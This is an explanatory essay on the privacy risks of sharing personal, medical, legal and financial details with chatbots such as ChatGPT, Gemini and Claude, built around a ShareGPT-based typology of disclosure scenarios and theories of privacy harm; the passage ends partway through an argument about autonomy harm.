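# Privacy risks of sharing personal, workplace, legal, medical and financial details with chatbots

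## What happens to a message sent to a chatbot

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer requests written in ordinary language, and they tend to answer better when given more detail. People therefore share test results, bank letters, emails from a manager and accounts of family quarrels. The text goes to the computers of a company that keeps a copy, and from there it can reach readers the user never had in mind, with consequences ranging from embarrassment to fraud. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes the benefit of disclosing something as concrete to the user, and the risk as abstract and hard to reason about.

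In an invented example, a nurse gets an email from a colleague on the same ward: "Could you take my Thursday? The man in bed 4 has HIV and hasn't told his wife, and I can't face her again." The signature gives the colleague's name, work email address and hospital. The nurse wants to say no, so she pastes the whole email into ChatGPT on her personal account and asks for a polite reply.

The nurse is the user. OpenAI is the provider, the company that runs the chatbot and stores its conversations. The colleague, the patient and the patient's wife are mentioned persons, people other than the user whose details appear in the conversation. They did not choose to be included and will probably never find out. An outside company is a firm other than the provider that receives data from the chatbot's site, such as an advertiser or an analytics service.

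Personally identifiable information (PII) means details that identify a person alone or in combination, such as a name, an email address or a passport number. The colleague's signature is PII by itself, while "bed 4" becomes PII when combined with the hospital's name and the date of the email, because together they identify one man. If the nurse cuts the signature and changes "the man in bed 4" to "a patient", a stranger could no longer identify anyone from the text, and a program that scans for names and addresses would flag nothing. The text is still sensitive information, which means information that could harm someone if the wrong audience saw it, whether or not it identifies anyone. This patient could be harmed if his wife saw the text, and she would hardly need his name to recognize him.

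Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction in an exchange they invented, in which a user passes on a doctor's email with a list of diagnosis codes. They class the name as PII and the diagnoses as non-identifiable but sensitive.

### Storage on the provider's servers

When the nurse presses Enter, the text goes to the provider's servers. According to Zhang and colleagues, most popular chatbots run there instead of on the user's device because the models need a lot of computing power and because providers moderate content. Under its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI also collects the user's IP address, browser, device, time of request and approximate location, and it already holds the name and contact details on the account. Even the careful version of the message therefore reaches the provider along with the nurse's identity, which makes the ward much easier to identify.

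OpenAI stores the chat log, including any pasted text and the chatbot's replies, on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and around the world. The user can read the log, as can anyone who gets into the account. OpenAI also allows a limited number of staff and contractors to read user content to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support or fix faults, handle legal matters, and improve its models. Users can opt out of only the last of these. OpenAI restricts and logs this access. It may also disclose data to government authorities or other third parties to meet a legal obligation, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms.

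If the nurse had used a ChatGPT Enterprise account paid for by the hospital, OpenAI would not train on her message by default, but the hospital's administrators could open it. Because she had pasted in a complaint about a shift, she may be more worried about her employer reading it than about the chatbot company doing so. On a work or school account for Gemini, the organisation's administrator controls the activity settings, and the user may not be able to see how long the chats are kept. If she registered a personal ChatGPT account with her hospital email address, OpenAI may tell the hospital that the account exists.

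OpenAI keeps a chat until the user deletes it, then removes it within 30 days, unless it has already stripped out identifying details and separated the chat from the user's account, or has to keep it for security or legal reasons. Temporary chats stay out of the user's history, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google deletes saved Gemini chats after 18 months by default, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), and users can change that to 3 months, 36 months or never. With the "Keep activity" setting off, Google holds new chats for 72 hours. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes deleted Claude chats from its storage within 30 days, but keeps chats for up to two years if its automated systems have flagged them as a breach of the usage policy.

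### Human review and training

Google sends a subset of Gemini chats to human reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors. They judge whether an answer was poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones. Google disconnects the chats from the user's account before contractors receive them, and keeps reviewed chats for up to three years. Deleting the chat history does not delete the reviewed copies, because they are no longer tied to the user's account. Disconnecting the chats protects the nurse, but it does not by itself remove the colleague's signature from the text.

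Turning off "Keep activity" or using a temporary chat keeps future Gemini chats away from the reviewers who work on improving the service, but reviewers who work on safety may still read them. Feedback is another exception, because a user who reports a bad answer with the setting off also submits the last 24 hours of her chats. Google may keep what its teams review for up to three years.

Training adjusts a model by exposing it to large amounts of text, which can include user conversations. Zhang and colleagues explain that the particular danger at this stop is that a model can memorise details from its training data and reproduce them in answer to someone else's prompt. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts. Users can turn it off and keep their history. OpenAI adds in *How your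 data is used to improve model performance* (2026) that the opt-out covers new conversations and that the company takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. Feedback is again an exception. If the nurse has opted out but clicks the thumbs-up under a nicely worded refusal, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, including her colleague's email.

Anthropic asks users to decide whether their chats can be used for training, whereas OpenAI sets a default. Anthropic (2025) gave existing Claude users until October 8, 2025 to choose, after which they had to do so before they could continue using it. If they allow training, the company may keep their chats in de-identified form for up to five years. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company separates these chats from the user's ID before anyone reviews them,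 and it uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Anthropic may still use chats flagged by its safety systems to train its internal safety models. Users who change their minds can stop future use of their chats for training, but the data remains in models that Anthropic has already trained.

The user controls all of these settings. Google says it processes personal data about other people when a user supplies it, and its example, summarising an email from a named contact, is close to the nurse's request. Anthropic says people without an account may have rights over their data in its training material, including access, deletion and objection, depending on where they live. It reserves the right to decline a request where it has a lawful reason. These rights are of limited use to the patient, who would have to suspect that a nurse had pasted his diagnosis into a chatbot before he could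 ask anyone to delete it.

### Memory

Memory consists of facts about a user that a chatbot saves from some conversations and uses in later ones. ChatGPT might save from the nurse's request that she works on a hospital ward and has a colleague who is struggling there, and use this weeks later when she asks for help with a rota. The person most likely to see these details without her intending it is someone using her device, such as a partner who borrows her laptop and gets an answer influenced by her earlier conversation.

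According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company stores saved memories separately from the chat history. The nurse has to delete both the chat and the memory, because deleting the chat does not necessarily delete the memory, and deleting the memory leaves the chat in place. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. She can also switch memory off, but her old chats will remain, and ChatGPT may draw new memories from them if she switches it back on. A summary page shows her much of what the system has retained, but OpenAI warns that it can leave things out. Google tells Gemini users simply to delete the chat, and notes that with memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise its answers.

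OpenAI turns the newer version of memory off by default in its workspaces for healthcare organisations. If an administrator makes it available, staff must not enter patients' health information while using it, because the contract that covers such data under US health privacy law does not cover this feature. A nurse using a personal account has no such contract.

### Shared links

Suppose the nurse sends the conversation to a friend to ask whether the reply sounds cold. She creates a shared link, a web address that lets anyone who has it open the conversation. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that links from personal accounts cannot be limited to particular people and do not expire. The friend can forward the link. The page omits the nurse's name by default but shows any names in the text, including the colleague's signature. She can delete the link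 to stop further access through it, but if the friend has continued the conversation in his own account, he keeps his copy. OpenAI does not intend these pages to appear in search engines, though Google has indexed some in the past. A link from a hospital workspace would open only for members of that workspace.

Anthropic has made the narrower option the default. According to Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people*, a Claude user normally invites named people by email, and they can view the chat but not copy it into their own accounts. According to Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*, users on individual plans can also create a link that works for anyone. The link leaves out attached files, which would have protected the colleague if the nurse had attached the email as a document instead of pasting it.

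### Code from outside companies

The web page where the nurse types also carries trackers, which are code from other firms' advertising or analytics services that reports what visitors do. OpenAI's *Cookie policy* lists marketing cookies (small files that let a firm recognise a browser) that may operate on chatgpt.com, including ones from Google, Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn, Reddit, Microsoft's Bing and Snapchat. OpenAI says it uses them to measure its marketing, and says elsewhere that it does not share conversations with advertisers. These companies may learn something about a visit, but the list is not evidence that any of them receives what the nurse types. Whether she can refuse these cookies on the site depends on the law where she lives, but she can block them in her browser anywhere.

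### Contextual integrity

Researchers often use contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, to explain what might be wrong in cases like the nurse's, where nobody has broken into anything. Under this theory, a flow of information violates privacy when it goes against the norms of the setting in which someone gave the information. Zhang and colleagues describe those norms with four parameters: the context, the actors, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which information may pass from one party to another. Tran, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, separate the actors into the sender, the recipient and the person whom the information concerns. In the nurse's case, the patient's diagnosis has by now passed from one party to another three times.

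| | Patient to ward staff | Colleague to nurse | Nurse to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Hospital care | A shift swap at work | A consumer writing tool |
| Actors | The patient tells staff about himself | One member of staff tells another about the patient | The nurse tells a company about the patient and the colleague |
| Type of information | Diagnosis, marriage | Diagnosis, marriage, the colleague's distress | Diagnosis, marriage, the colleague's distress and signature |
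| Transmission principle | Confidence, for the sake of treatment | Professional confidence, stretched to cover a rota problem | OpenAI's terms, which the nurse accepted and the patient did not |

The provider's settings for storage, review and training affect almost entirely the transmission principle. They change how long the company keeps the diagnosis and what it may do with it, but the company still receives it. Removing the signature changes the type of information. The nurse could instead have typed that a colleague wanted her to cover a shift and she would rather not. That would have worked just as well for a polite refusal, without mentioning the patient.

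To reach a verdict using the theory, somebody has to establish what the norms are, and they may be unsettled. For example, a hospital that has approved a chatbot and signed a contract for patient data has arguably changed the norms for its staff. Zhang and colleagues also note that an analyst can study the transmission principle from the technical system, but the context, the actors and the types of information depend on how people use it. Researchers need real conversations to study those three elements.

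Real chatbot conversations are hard for outside researchers to get, because providers hold the logs and the logs contain users' private information. Researchers have therefore relied on a few sources. Some collections, such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, come from people who used a free chatbot site on terms that allowed their chats to be collected. The ShareGPT collection holds 50,496 conversations that users of a browser extension shared between December 2022 and March 2023, many perhaps without expecting strangers to read them. Researchers can also ask volunteers to donate their histories, which personal ChatGPT accounts let them export. Anthropic's Clio system uses AI to report patterns across Claude conversations, but this is the company's own analysis. Each source has its own bias. People who know that researchers will read their chats may hold back, people share the conversations they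 think are worth showing, and volunteers may not resemble those who would refuse. Zhang and colleagues chose ShareGPT partly because its users did not know that anyone was observing them and so probably censored themselves less, but studying people without their knowledge also raises ethical concerns.

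## A typology of disclosure scenarios from 200 ChatGPT conversations

Zhang and colleagues set out to learn what sensitive information people give ChatGPT, and in what circumstances. They read 200 of the ShareGPT conversations by hand and sorted the disclosures into a typology of disclosure scenarios, which are recurring situations in which a user gives a chatbot sensitive information. They described the scenarios by context, topic, purpose and way of prompting, and noted the harm that might follow from each category. The researchers drew on contextual integrity, labelling the PII in each conversation to cover the types of information and the actors, and building the scenarios to cover the context.

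### Choosing the conversations

The researchers had 50,496 conversations, too many to read closely, so they first ran them through Microsoft's *Presidio*, a toolkit that searches text for PII. It flagged about 30,000. About 7,000 of these averaged more than one detected item of PII per message, and the other 23,000 averaged fewer than one. In the first version of the paper, from September 2023, Zhang and colleagues report drawing 100 conversations at random from each group. They sampled the smaller group more heavily because they were looking for sensitive disclosures. In the published version, they leave out this split and describe drawing random batches until no new themes emerged, a common stopping rule in qualitative research. The 200 conversations contained 10,380 messages, with between 2 and 572 in each and an average of about 52.

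The typology draws only on conversations flagged by a PII detector, so the roughly 20,000 unflagged conversations had no chance of selection, whatever their subject. The nurse's careful version of her request, which mentions a patient's HIV but no names, would probably have gone unflagged. So would conversations whose PII the toolkit missed, and Microsoft warns that it may not find all sensitive information. The sample was still fairly broad, since Presidio also flagged dates, places, nationalities and religions, and the researchers found many sensitive personal experiences that users described without the usual PII. But it would tend to miss frank questions about a symptom or a debt that contained no identifying details.

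The users were also an unusual group, and Zhang and colleagues accept that people willing to share conversations through the browser extension may not represent chatbot users in general. Eccleston's *ShareGPT*, the extension's store page, offers a way to share "wildest" ChatGPT conversations with friends through permanent links. According to the *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K*, the compilers scraped the conversations through ShareGPT's programming interface before it shut down, and they expect most of the text to be in English and other Western languages. The argument that these users censored themselves less is only partly right. They did not expect researchers to read their conversations, but many presumably expected a friend to, and someone hiding a debt from his family would probably not have shared a conversation about it.

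### Finding the PII and deciding whose it was

The researchers built a web tool that displayed each conversation with Presidio's detections highlighted. For each type of PII, such as names or phone numbers, a coder recorded whether the conversation actually contained it and whom it concerned. The options were self (the user), others, both, and unknown. Two researchers labelled 50 conversations independently, compared their answers and wrote rules to settle disagreements. They labelled another 50 under those rules, and then one of them labelled the remaining 100 alone.

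Many of Presidio's detections were wrong. It labeled phone numbers as passport numbers, and it flagged public figures such as Taylor Swift and placeholders such as 123-456-7890. After removing these errors and adding the few items Presidio had missed, the coders found PII in 106 of the 200 conversations. The other 94 had been included by mistake, so counts that rely on this kind of software alone may be unreliable.

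The rules left much to the coder's judgment. If she could not tell whether a name was real, she was to consider whether people would use a real name in similar everyday situations. If she could not tell whether information was private, she was to search for it online. Some of the rules on ownership were assumptions. Dates in transaction histories and other documents that looked personal counted as the user's own, while timestamps in messages between people counted as both the user's and someone else's. A web address in a very specific request counted as the user's. Where several labels seemed to apply, the coder chose unknown and made a note. Coders following these rules probably missed some mentioned persons. For example, a bookkeeper who pasted in a client's transactions without explaining whose they were could easily be recorded as disclosing her own.

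The coders measured their agreement with a statistic called Gwet's AC1, which runs from −1 to 1. As *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* explains, it corrects the agreement actually observed for the agreement to expect by chance:

AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the second batch of 50, apart from perfect scores of 1 for IP addresses and US bank numbers, the scores ranged from 0.81 for dates and for nationality, religion or politics to 0.93 for phone numbers, with names at 0.89. These scores are high, but AC1 can easily be high for rare items. Suppose two coders check 50 conversations for passport numbers and each marks two, with only one in common. They agree on 48 of the 50, or 0.96. AC1 is also 0.96, but kappa, an older statistic of the same form that estimates chance agreement differently, is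 0.48. Many statisticians prefer AC1 for rare items for this reason, but its scores cannot be judged on the scale used for kappa. The perfect score for bank numbers may mean little more than that both coders kept answering "no", and Zhang and colleagues do not report how many bank numbers they found.

The confirmed PII included names, email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, passport numbers, web addresses, dates, places and nationalities. One user, apparently an elementary school teacher, asked for a teaching plan and gave the grade, the school and its district. Those details and the subject of the lessons might together identify the user.

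Some of the PII was irrelevant to the task. For example, users who wanted help with faulty code left two phone numbers in it, perhaps from testing. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) gives a larger count from WildChat prompts. For one language model, 691 of the 804 personal details in those prompts could be removed without spoiling the answer, 58 could be replaced with something vaguer, and 55 had to stay. Names could be removed in 135 of 152 cases. Health information could be removed in only 3 of 6. Six cases are too few to generalize from, but the result would make sense if people who mention an illness usually want advice about it.

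The coders also found users disclosing other people's PII. Zhang and colleagues call this common in tasks that involved friends, colleagues or clients, but they publish no totals for the four labels. In one conversation, a resident complaining about living conditions pasted in an email exchange with the staff member handling the complaint. The exchange contained both people's names, email addresses and phone numbers, so each of those types would count as both the user's and someone else's.

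### The four dimensions

To build the scenarios, two researchers read the 106 confirmed conversations and wrote extensive summaries of them. They then used affinity diagramming, in which they put each conversation on a sticky note, grouped notes with similar themes, and worked out labels for the groups over several rounds. The categories therefore came from the conversations rather than from a predefined list of privacy risks. The researchers do not report how often two people would put the same conversation in the same group.

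Context is the part of life a request comes from, which can be work-related, academic-related or life-related. It matters because different norms apply in each. A company may forbid its employees to give work data to ChatGPT, but no such rule covers a person's account of her own weekend.

The typology has eight conversation topics: business, assignment, programming, financial, legal, medical, life and entertainment. Zhang and colleagues regard some of these as inherently more sensitive, especially the financial and medical topics, because a useful question about money or health tends to include transactions or a diagnosis.

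Purpose is what the user wants from the chatbot: to generate content, get plans or advice, answer a question, analyse data, or chat. Users can disclose quite different amounts of information about the same topic depending on their purpose. Asking what a drug is for reveals little, but someone who wants a plan for living with an illness has to describe the illness and probably their daily life.

The remaining dimension is the way of prompting, or how the user tries to get what she wants. The full list of categories appears only in the codebook, an appendix that defines each label and describes its potential privacy risks. With a direct command, the user asks a simple question with little background, so she shares little, though even this may reveal her interests. When she interactively defines the task, she adds information over several rounds. When she has ChatGPT handle a task based on given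 text, she supplies a lot of material before asking for anything. In role-playing, she assigns the chatbot a part, such as a teacher or a therapist. This may involve a lot of information, but it can be hard to tell whether the information is true or whose it is, and the choice of part may hint at her job or feelings. In jailbreaking, she tries to push the chatbot past its limits. A leak could damage her reputation if she has asked for something violent or harmful, though she does not necessarily share more data.

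### The risks assigned to each category

The following table gives the risks in the codebook for the contexts, topics and purposes.

| Dimension | Category | Risk in the codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Work-related | The user exposes confidential business information or workplace messages, and may break workplace rules |
| Context | Academic-related | Others discover that the user passed off AI text as her own, which harms her reputation |
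| Context | Life-related | A leak harms the user's reputation, or her relationships if other people appear in the text; organisations use the data to target advertising |
| Topic | Business | The details are confidential, or reveal the user's location or company |
| Topic | Assignment | Others accuse the user of plagiarism; the assignment reveals her field of study |
| Topic | Programming | Usually limited, unless the code contains phone numbers or email addresses |
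| Topic | Financial | Fraud on the user's accounts becomes more likely |
| Topic | Legal | A leak of confidential information has consequences for the attorney, the client or the case |
| Topic | Medical | Autonomy harm, if the people involved do not know that someone is sharing their medical information |
| Topic | Life | A leak harms reputation, or relationships if other people appear in the text |
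| Topic | Entertainment | Usually limited, because most of the content is fiction; greater if the user adds personal details or asks for inappropriate content |
| Purpose | Generate content | Others discover that AI wrote the text, which harms the user's reputation or leads to accusations of plagiarism |
| Purpose | Generate plans or advice | The user adds personal details so that the chatbot has enough context |
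| Purpose | Answer questions | Usually lower, since the details resemble those in a web search, but they can reveal interests |
| Purpose | Analyse data | The data leaks, or sharing it violates someone's privacy; it may reveal more about the user's work |
| Purpose | Casual conversation | The user relaxes and reveals more about her life, and the details may identify her |

Some entries, such as fraud and damage to a relationship, are harms in the ordinary sense. The entry for plans and advice is closer to an explanation of why people disclose more, and it doesn't cover what would happen to them afterwards. The entries for academic work, assignments and generated content mostly concern the risk of others finding out that the user had help from AI. Several users in the sample worried about this, including one writing a book who told ChatGPT to make sure nobody would find out that AI had written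 it. A student's essay could contain no personal information and still cause this kind of trouble if a tutor saw the conversation.

Several harms appear in only one row of the table but could reasonably appear in others. The codebook lists advertisers only under the life-related context, although a small business owner's plans would surely interest them too. It lists fraud only under the financial topic, but one programming conversation contained passwords along with the user's name and email address. A harm's absence from a category's row therefore does not mean that the category is safe from it.

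The body of the article gives risks only for the eight topics, so the advertising entry and everything else about contexts and purposes come from the codebook. The two versions match closely on most topics but differ on medicine. In the article, Zhang and colleagues give the medical topic the same risk as the legal one, that confidential information about doctors, patients or the case could have serious implications if it leaked. In the codebook, they name autonomy harm, the loss of control over choices about oneself, including choices about one's own information. Under the article's version, the nurse's patient is harmed only if the conversation gets out, but under the codebook's he may already have been harmed when she pressed Enter, because someone else had decided where his diagnosis would go. Zhang and colleagues do not define autonomy harm or argue for listing it as the medical risk.

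The article also omits one of the codebook's five ways of prompting, handling a task based on given text. This is an odd omission for a typology of disclosure because this approach includes pasting in emails, contracts and medical letters, and the codebook notes that it can lead users to share significantly more data.

### Classifying two conversations

An attorney in the sample tells ChatGPT that he will deliver the opening statement in a case. He shares a text containing information about his client and asks for a statement of three to five minutes based on it. Zhang and colleagues print this as their example of the legal topic. Its other labels follow from the codebook's definitions:

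1. The context is work-related, because he is doing his job.
2. The topic is legal.
3. The purpose is to generate content, because he wants a finished piece of writing.
4. The way of prompting is to handle a task based on given text. With only the article's four options, the closest fit would be a direct command, which the codebook associates with sharing very little. That would misdescribe a message full of client information.
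5. The client's details belong to others. The attorney's description of his own role concerns himself.

Each label brings its own risk. The work context means the attorney may have broken his firm's rules. The legal topic means a leak could harm him, his client and the case, and the purpose means he could be embarrassed if people learn that AI wrote his speech. The client has the most to lose from a leak but no say in what the attorney shares, while only the attorney would face the embarrassment. The typology usefully separates these risks, but it has no rule for combining them or deciding which is the most serious.

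The therapist conversation is harder to classify. A user asks ChatGPT to act as a therapist, describes personal experiences and seeks advice over many rounds. The context is life-related and the topic is life. The purpose is probably to generate advice, although such talk can become casual conversation. Zhang and colleagues use the conversation to illustrate one way of prompting, interactively defining the task, because the user kept adding detail in reply to the chatbot. But the user also assigned ChatGPT a role, which is how the codebook defines role-playing. The distinction matters because information shared in role-playing may not be genuine, according to the codebook, while information shared through interactive prompting is expected to be genuine and to be followed by more. Interactive prompting seems a much better description of this conversation, since the user invented the therapist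 but the experiences were, as far as anyone can tell, real.

Topics also overlap. One example of the life topic is a user who complains about a friend and adds that he thinks he has a certain condition, which the researchers redacted. A different coder might have called that medical. The nurse's email from the previous section raises a similar problem. She only wants to turn down a shift, so a coder who went by the task might file her conversation under business or life. That would leave the autonomy harm listed under medicine out of the analysis, even though the most sensitive fact in the text is that a patient has HIV. A single topic label works less well when the sensitive information is incidental to what the user is asking about.

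### Pasted tables and gradual disclosure

Zhang and colleagues found that conversations about data analysis were particularly prone to sensitive disclosures, because many users copied a whole table into ChatGPT and asked what it showed. One user said the next messages would contain a transaction history from a cryptocurrency platform, and asked for a detailed analysis once all of it had been sent.

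The way people handle a table helps to explain this. Someone who describes her spending in her own words has to type each fact, so she will normally leave out what she does not need. Someone who pastes a bank statement shares every row unless she takes the time to remove some. She may want to know only how much she spends on food, but the statement also includes her salary, her pharmacy and the friend to whom she sends money each month. If the table covers customers or patients, every row may describe someone else, and the user may not have read most of the rows. She can easily decide to share the whole document without thinking about each fact in it.

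A few users took precautions. One who wanted help analysing messages from patients replaced every name with a placeholder. This removed the most obvious PII, but the messages presumably still described symptoms and treatment, which ChatGPT needed for the analysis. It is harder to protect people in such cases than when the task doesn't need the sensitive data, as with an unused spreadsheet column that the user can delete.

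Prompting step by step also leads users to disclose more. A user asks for something, finds the answer too general, and explains a little more. Sometimes the chatbot asks for the detail itself. In the therapist conversation, ChatGPT offered advice and the user replied with more specifics, much as two people might talk. Each addition is small compared with what the user has already said, and holding it back would seem to waste the effort so far. The user never decides whether to share the full account that builds up, whereas someone pasting a table can at least look it over before sending it.

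Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern in individual conversations but did not measure it. In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 100,342 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot had made public through shared links. They used a language model to identify disclosures in the users' messages and then examined the conversations that were too long for the model to process at once. The model found 1,182 disclosures in 407 of these. When each conversation was divided into quarters by number of user messages, the first three quarters contained 12.6%, 12.1% and 15.3% of the disclosures, and the last contained 60%.

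That fits the idea that people disclose more later on, but the share barely moves for the first three quarters of a conversation and then quadruples. If users gradually came to trust the chatbot, one would expect a steadier rise. Mollaeefar and colleagues point out that the nature of the task could explain the result just as well, since people may give background first and specific details later, and some problems cannot be solved without sensitive information. A user might spend an hour on the wording of a cover letter and add her name and address at the end. The researchers also counted disclosures rather than conversations, so a small number of very long chats with many late disclosures could account for much of the 60%. The figures make it likely that long conversations end with more personal information than they began with, but it would take an experiment to establish that the chatbot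 drew it out.

### How much the typology can support

Three contexts, eight topics, five purposes and four ways of prompting allow 480 combinations, or 600 with the codebook's fifth way of prompting. With only 106 conversations, at least 374 of the 480 combinations must be empty if each conversation has one label per dimension. Some are empty because they make little sense, such as an academic assignment completed through casual conversation. Others may be common in life but missing from the sample by chance. The researchers kept sampling until they found no new themes, which is some reason to think the individual categories are reasonably complete for ShareGPT users. It doesn't show that the sample covers the combinations, and a risk may depend on the combination. For example, pasting a table of one's own spending and pasting a table of a client's can both be financial data analysis, but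 only sharing the client's is likely to break a rule at work.

The sample cannot show how common these disclosures are. Although 106 of the 200 conversations contained real PII, the researchers sampled only flagged conversations and favoured the dense ones. If 100 came from the dense group and 100 from the rest, as the first version of the paper says, the number of the 30,000 flagged conversations containing real PII could range from about 8,400 (if all the dense conversations in the sample and 6 of the others contained it) to about 23,400 (if 6 of the dense ones and all the others did). Neither extreme is likely, but Zhang and colleagues do not say how many of the 106 came from each group, so the data cannot narrow the range. They also give no totals for the individual categories. Their finding that data analysis is particularly prone to disclosure is based on their reading of the conversations,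 not on a measured rate.

The conversations also all date from ChatGPT's first months, before it had memory. A typology that treats each conversation separately suits that version better than the current one.

The evidence is weakest on risks. The coders had only transcripts, so they could not see what users were thinking, and the researchers acknowledge that it was sometimes unclear whether a name was real or fictional. They did not follow up with users to find out whether an employer objected, a relationship suffered or a thief got into an account. The codebook's wording is suitably cautious, with "could" or "might" in almost every entry, but it includes no estimate of how likely or serious any of the harms would be. The table does not rank fraud resulting from a pasted transaction history above a tutor's suspicion about an essay. The typology works better as a list of possibilities to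 investigate. The researchers used it this way when they recruited people for the study's 19 interviews, asking about scenarios in a questionnaire so that they did not have to ask directly what data people had shared.

Leakage is a partial exception, because it had already happened to every conversation in the sample. Zhang and colleagues refer to the "ShareGPT data leak" and note that other developers have widely used the collection to train their own models. The users had wanted to show a conversation to somebody, but it ended up in a file that strangers could download. The researchers therefore quoted nothing word for word and removed all PII from what they published. They could not know whether anyone else who downloaded the file had recognised the attorney's client.

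## How a disclosure can harm the user or someone else

If nobody who downloaded the ShareGPT file recognised the attorney's client, it isn't obvious that the leak harmed him. American judges face the same question when people sue companies over personal data, and they often dismiss the lawsuit because the plaintiff cannot show a financial or physical injury. In *Privacy Harms*, Citron and Solove (2022) argue that judges should recognise more kinds of injury. They define harms as injuries, setbacks, losses or impairments to well-being that leave people or society worse off, and sort privacy harms into seven types: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms.

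Suppose a man with Parkinson's disease shows his daughter a letter from his neurologist. It gives his name, address and diagnosis, and says his reactions have slowed. She pastes the whole letter into ChatGPT on her personal account and asks how to persuade him to stop driving. The disclosure scenarios mostly involve economic, reputational, relationship and autonomy harm. Each would require a different chain of events after she sends the message.

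### From typing to injury

Economic harm is a loss of money or of something's value. In a typical fraud, a user types account details into a chatbot, a thief obtains the stored copy and uses it to pass as the account holder, and the bank lets a payment through. The victim is the account holder, who may be a client whose statement a bookkeeper pasted in. The fraud fails if any step fails, and even when every step succeeds, it is hard to prove afterwards that the disclosure led to the loss. Citron and Solove note that victims struggle to connect an identity theft to a particular data breach.

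A disclosure can also cost people money without any theft. *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms* (Veitch, Shem and colleagues, 2026) describes an app that gave drivers feedback on their driving. The app sent their data to a broker, which sold it to their insurers, and the insurers raised premiums for drivers who seemed too aggressive. The father would pay more only if his diagnosis reached his car insurer by some similar route.

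Reputational harm is an injury to a person's standing in the community, which can make them lose work, business or friends. It happens when someone reads the conversation, works out whom it concerns, believes it and thinks less of that person. The reader must also know the person or have dealings with them, whereas a thief anywhere in the world can use a stolen password. The injured person may be the user, such as a student whose tutor learns that a chatbot wrote their essay, or anyone the user has described.

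It has become easier to identify the person a text is about. Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI tool had conducted with professionals, with some details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) took the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work and used language models with web search to match 6 of them to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents. Some of the scientists had said they lacked confidence in their technical skills or had criticised colleagues, so Li lists possible harm to reputations and relationships, though the study did not check whether any had occurred. Published research is also unusually easy to search for. A stranger would find it much harder to identify the father from a description of his symptoms if the letter's name and address were missing.

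Relationship harm is damage to relationships that matter for a person's health, well-being or place in society. Citron and Solove divide it into an immediate loss of confidentiality and a later loss of trust. Both can happen in very few steps, without a leak from the provider. The father might borrow his daughter's laptop and find the conversation, or she might mention it. He could then stop showing her his letters, and both would be worse off.

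Autonomy harms restrict, undermine, inhibit or unduly influence people's choices. Citron and Solove divide them into coercion, manipulation, failure to inform, thwarted expectations, lack of control, and chilling effects, in which fear of exposure deters people from lawful activities. Thwarted expectations arise when a company undermines a person's choice, for instance by breaking a promise about how it will use data. If a user turned off training and the provider trained on her chats anyway, that alone would harm her. Targeted advertising can also thwart expectations. If a user discusses her debts believing that no advertiser will learn of them, and then sees loan offers, she has lost no money, but someone has used her words in a way she did not choose.

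Judges have mostly given little weight to this kind of harm. When Chase Manhattan sold its customers' data in breach of its own privacy policy, a New York court found no actual harm because the customers had only received offers they could decline. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, does treat a broken privacy promise as sufficient harm. Its critics James Cooper and Joshua Wright object that an unexpected use of data is not always harmful, citing an app that shares records of how people use their ovens. Citron and Solove reply that customers cannot weigh the risks of a practice they know nothing about. That is a good reason to punish the company, but the oven's owner may not be much worse off.

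### When someone else does the typing

The father illustrates interdependent privacy, which *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) describes as the situation where one person's actions, or failure to act, may affect the privacy of others. *A Survey on Interdependent Privacy* (Humbert, Trubert and Huguenin, 2019) traces the term to a 2013 paper about people who gave apps access to their friends' data on social networks. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used such access to collect information about the Facebook friends of people who had taken its survey. Email creates a similar problem. Benjamin Mako Hill ran his own mail server for 15 years, then realised Google had most of his emails anyway because the people he wrote to used Gmail.

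Chatbot users also share details about other people. Zhang and colleagues saw this in the ShareGPT conversations, and *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports that participants in an experiment gave chatbots details about friends or relatives. The people mentioned can suffer any of the harms above.

Humbert and colleagues distinguish data that features several people from data that seems to concern one person but reveals something about another. The neurologist's letter mainly features the father. If he had Huntington's disease, the letter would also reveal something about his daughter's health, because each child of an affected parent has a one in two chance of inheriting it. She would then have a strong claim to seek advice about it, and he could hardly expect to decide alone who should know. So the person mentioned does not always have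 a greater interest in a fact than the user does.

### Whether the father is harmed if nothing leaks

An argument for the autonomy harm in Zhang and colleagues' codebook can start from Citron and Solove's account of lack of control, by which they mean being unable to make certain choices about one's own data or to curtail its uses:

1. Who learns of the father's illness is a choice about his own life, and he chose to tell his daughter.
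2. She then chose another recipient, a company that keeps a copy, without asking him.
3. He cannot reverse her choice, because the controls belong to her account.
4. He has therefore lost control over information about himself, and this loss is a harm even if nobody ever reads the letter.

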